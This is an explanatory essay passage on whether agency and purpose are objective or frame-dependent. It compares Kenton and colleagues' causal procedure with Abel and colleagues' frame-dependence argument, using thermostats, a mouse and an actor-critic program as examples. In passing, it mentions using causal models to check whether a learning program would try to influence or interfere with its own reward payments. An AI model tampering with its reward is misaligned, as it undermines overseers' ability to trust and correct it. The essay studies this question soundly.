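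In Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example, leaving the designer's blueprint out of the model makes the thermometer look like a decision. If the model keeps the blueprint but leaves out whether the readings are correct, the procedure labels the thermometer as the thing valued, because the designer chooses a blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues deny that such models contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism variable means different things in them. It describes how a workshop turns blueprints into thermometers when the blueprint is included, and how often each kind of thermometer gets made when it is not. A change in the temperature scale can affect how often each kind gets made even if it does not affect how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers.

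The number of agents can change too. Suppose a program with an actor and a critic, like the one described earlier, chooses between a red button that gives 1 point and a blue button that gives none. Someone then swaps the rewards. The actor keeps pressing red until the critic's reward estimates change.

When the model includes the critic's estimates, the procedure finds two agents, one that values high estimates and one that values accurate ones. Neither values the reward itself. A coarser model leaves out the critic and contains only the action, its effect on the environment and the reward. Because the estimates can't be held fixed in this model, the action adapts to changes in the reward after further learning, and the procedure finds a single agent that values the reward.

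Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, but they do not accept every diagram of the system. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to a co-author that the detailed variables could be drawn with the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism. The usual analysis of such diagrams would then imply that the system is not trying to influence the payment, which Kenton and colleagues say is wrong in any practical sense. Their procedure rejects this diagram because the actor would follow a different rule if its score depended differently on the estimates. For a given set of variables, then, there is a correct answer about which parts are agents, but that answer can differ for another set.

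### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, published in 2025, David Abel and 15 colleagues extend this point to agency in general. One of them, Jonathan Richens, is also a co-author of *Discovering Agents*. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A system has agency only if it is a distinct individual, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in order to pursue that goal.
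2. To find out whether a system meets each of these conditions, someone must first commit to something else.
3. The choice of each commitment is arbitrary.
4. So whether a system has agency is relative to a set of arbitrary commitments, which together make up a reference frame.

The conditions come largely from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. Abel and colleagues expect that a different definition would also need a frame.

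| Condition | What someone must choose first | Example of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | A person holding a stick may end at the hand or at the tip of the stick |
| Source of action | A set of causal variables | One model of a system contains an agent and another does not |
| Goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones | A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
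| Adaptation | The changes in behavior that count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs |

The example of the stick comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Abel and colleagues also mention a learning program built on a neural network. The agent could be the whole network and its source of random numbers, or just the last few layers. Which policy counts as best may depend on where one draws the agent's boundary.

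The argument about goals relies on a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a system values from what it does. Any behavior is consistent with the system valuing nothing at all, because every action would then be equally good. To reject that explanation, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or for ones that people find useful.

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A rule that gives each input its own output seems adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but it seems fixed if adapting means responding differently to an input it has received before.

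Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have not yet defined a frame mathematically or given a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

The premise that every test needs prior commitments is convincing, but it does not imply that changing them changes the verdict on every system. Abel and colleagues' supporting claims are more modest. They say, for instance, that "there exist cases" in which one choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not. In other cases the verdict is stable. A person feeling their way with a stick would choose a new route if the old one led into a ditch, whether the model of the person ends at the hand or at the tip of the stick. The rock that happens to fit a pipe does not adapt, whether one tests the rock alone or the rock and the pipe together.

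The result about valuing nothing is also weaker when experimenters can intervene, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge in passing. Suppose someone moves the cheese from side to side ten times and gives the mouse time to learn after each move. If an indifferent mouse chose a side at random each time, it would match the cheese all ten times with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Indifference remains possible, and rejecting it still requires a principle, but scientists ordinarily use the same principle to reject unlikely coincidences, so it isn't chosen to make the mouse count as an agent.

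Zadeh's point can support the causal definition. A thermostat adapts its output to the room's temperature but not to the wiring of the heater, while the person who installed it can adapt to both. Calling a system adaptive without saying what it adapts to is like calling a house near without saying what it is near to. Once someone names a place, anyone can measure the distance. The causal definition specifies that the policy must adapt to changes in what the system's actions do. Other definitions could specify something else, but they would then define different properties.

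### Relative to a frame, but not up to the observer

Suppose the sleeping passenger from the earlier example wakes up and walks toward the front of the train at 5 kilometers an hour while the train travels at 100. Her speed relative to the track is 105 kilometers an hour, regardless of what an observer would like it to be.

A test of purpose can also go against the expectations of the observer who set it up. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees, which one could describe as having the goal of keeping it there. To make this testable, suppose the thermostat sends a number to a heating system, which normally brings the room to that temperature. An observer who believes the thermostat wants the room at 20 chooses the frame by drawing the boundary around the thermostat, picking the number and the room's temperature as variables, and giving the thermostat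 a month to adapt. An engineer then alters the heating so that the room always ends up 4 degrees below the number sent. Something that wanted the room at 20, and had found out about the change, would send 24. The thermostat continues to send 20, and the room stays at 16.

The observer could reply that the thermostat's goal was to send the number 20. No change to the heating or the room can count against this, because the goal is now the behavior itself. By the same reasoning, a rock would have the goal of staying where it is. The causal definition excludes such goals by requiring the thing valued to be an effect of the decision, and therefore a separate variable. Any causal model has to distinguish causes from their effects, so this requirement was not invented to deal with broken thermostats.

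A verdict on purpose can therefore be relative to a frame without being a matter of anyone's choice. But we can't convert between frames for agency as fully as we can for speed. If we know the passenger's speed relative to the train, we can add the train's speed to get her speed relative to the track, and subtract it to go back. For agency, we can sometimes derive a coarser model from a detailed one by leaving out variables and merging others, as Kenton and colleagues do for a player of slot machines, but we can't recover the detailed model from the coarser one alone. Kenton and colleagues leave a general theory of such simplifications, for diagrams that include agents, to future work.

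Without that theory, we can't always calculate what the verdict in one frame implies about the verdict in another, though this doesn't make either verdict a matter of opinion. The comparison with speed therefore rests partly on a hope about how the theory will turn out.

### Requirements on good variables

The claim that the commitments are arbitrary is harder to assess. It is true if it means that logic does not require any particular frame, but the same is true of the choice of variables for studying a pendulum. There are several reasons to reject the stronger claim that one frame is as good as another.

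Kenton and colleagues list requirements that variables should meet before anyone runs the procedure. It must be clear how to measure each variable and its mechanism, and how to change them from outside. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping. The variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Suppose an experimenter used "the mouse is on the left" and "the mouse is on the right" as two yes-or-no variables. Setting one to "yes" would force the other to "no", which would look like causation even though both describe the same fact. Using a single variable for which side the mouse is on avoids this problem.

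The philosopher James Woodward has also argued that some choices of variables are better than others for discovering causes. Variables that lump together things with different effects are poor choices. Total cholesterol is a standard example, because the effect of raising it depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. An experimenter who measured "the amount of good things in the left tunnel" would have a similar problem if the good things included both cheese and water. Adding more might attract the mouse or leave it unmoved, depending on which the experimenter added and whether the mouse was hungry or thirsty. Measuring cheese and water separately would remove the ambiguity.

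These requirements don't exclude every silly goal, and they don't need to, because we can test the goals that remain. The rock's supposed goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock involves a variable we can measure, since we can ask people what they think it is. But if we gave them glasses that make rocks look like sponges, the rock would do nothing about it, so the hypothesis fails even though the frame is acceptable. Ashby's requirement that the system be predictable also helps rule out bad frames, because a frame that omits the cheese will give inconsistent predictions once the cheese starts to move.

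The observer's interests still have some influence. Kenton and colleagues first advise that variables should represent "aspects of the environment that we are concerned with". A critic can argue that if the observer's interests determine the frame, and the frame determines the verdict, then the verdict depends on those interests.

Whether the verdict depends on the observer depends on how it is stated. "The mouse's steering adapts to where the cheese usually is" names the variables, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about cheese, just as a patient's blood pressure doesn't depend on the doctor's interest in it. "The mouse is an agent" leaves the variables out, and two people who fill them in differently may disagree without either being mistaken. The charge of observer-dependence is therefore correct for the shorter statement, which is the one people usually make. A defender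 who wants an observer-independent verdict has to use the longer statement or show that every good frame gives the same result.

### When two good frames disagree

Good frames sometimes give different results. Some apparent disagreements are about different systems. Under the causal definition, a thermostat without its designers is not an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are. This is no more puzzling than a car weighing more with passengers in it. Abel and colleagues anticipate this response to the argument about boundaries, so they argue separately that the other conditions also depend on frames. In other cases, a model is missing a variable that matters, and more experiments will reveal the gap, as they would for the experimenter who did not know about the cheese.

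Both models of the program with two buttons, however, can meet all the requirements. An engineer can measure and alter the critic's estimates as easily as the payments. The detailed model has two agents, neither of which values the payment, while the coarser model has a single agent that does.

A defender of objective purpose can reply that both models make the same predictions about everything the program will do, including that it will learn to press blue after the swap. Similarly, a company can try to make a profit while its sales department tries to sell as much as possible and its finance department tries to forecast sales accurately, and nobody has to decide whether the company or the departments are the real agents.

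Observers may even disagree about whether there are any agents at all. Kenton and colleagues note that the procedure's result on this question may depend on the model's level of detail. In a model of every transistor in the computer, each transistor follows the same physical rule whatever reward the buttons give. No mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds no agents. A critic can now make a stronger version of Maturana and Varela's argument. On this version, the most complete description of the program contains no purposes. They appear only when someone decides to ignore most of the details, and nothing in the computer determines which details to ignore.

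The defender's best answer is a comparison with temperature. A single molecule has no temperature, and a list of the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a gas does not mention one. Yet someone with that list could calculate the temperature and would get the same result as a thermometer, whether or not they cared about it. Similarly, someone who simulated every transistor could swap the payments in the simulation, let it run and find that the presses changed from red to blue. They might never think to look for this pattern, but on this view they would not create it by looking, because it follows from the details they already have.

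An objector can still reply that physicists agree on how to get from molecules to temperature, but nobody has shown that there is one correct way to group transistors into an actor, a critic or a player who wants points. There are so many possible groupings that a person could probably find one that makes almost any record of behavior look purposive. This objection is serious if people devise the grouping after seeing the record, but weaker if they must choose it beforehand and then apply it to changes they have not yet tried, because most contrived groupings would fail.

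More than one grouping may pass such a test, as both models of the program do. Abel and colleagues suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett. But the two models predict the same presses, and which explains more depends on what someone needs explained. An engineer who wants to know why the program was slow to change buttons needs the detailed model, which includes the critic. The coarser model shows more directly whether the program would interfere with the payments. Kenton and colleagues use it for this purpose because, they say, the detailed model would need a new theory of what two agents jointly try to influence.

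The needs of these two people affect which model they use but not what either model implies. Neither can make the diagram that shows the critic as the only agent pass the tests, or make a program with fixed estimates switch to blue. If they accept both models and still disagree about whether the program contains one agent or two, no further experiment on the program will settle the disagreement.
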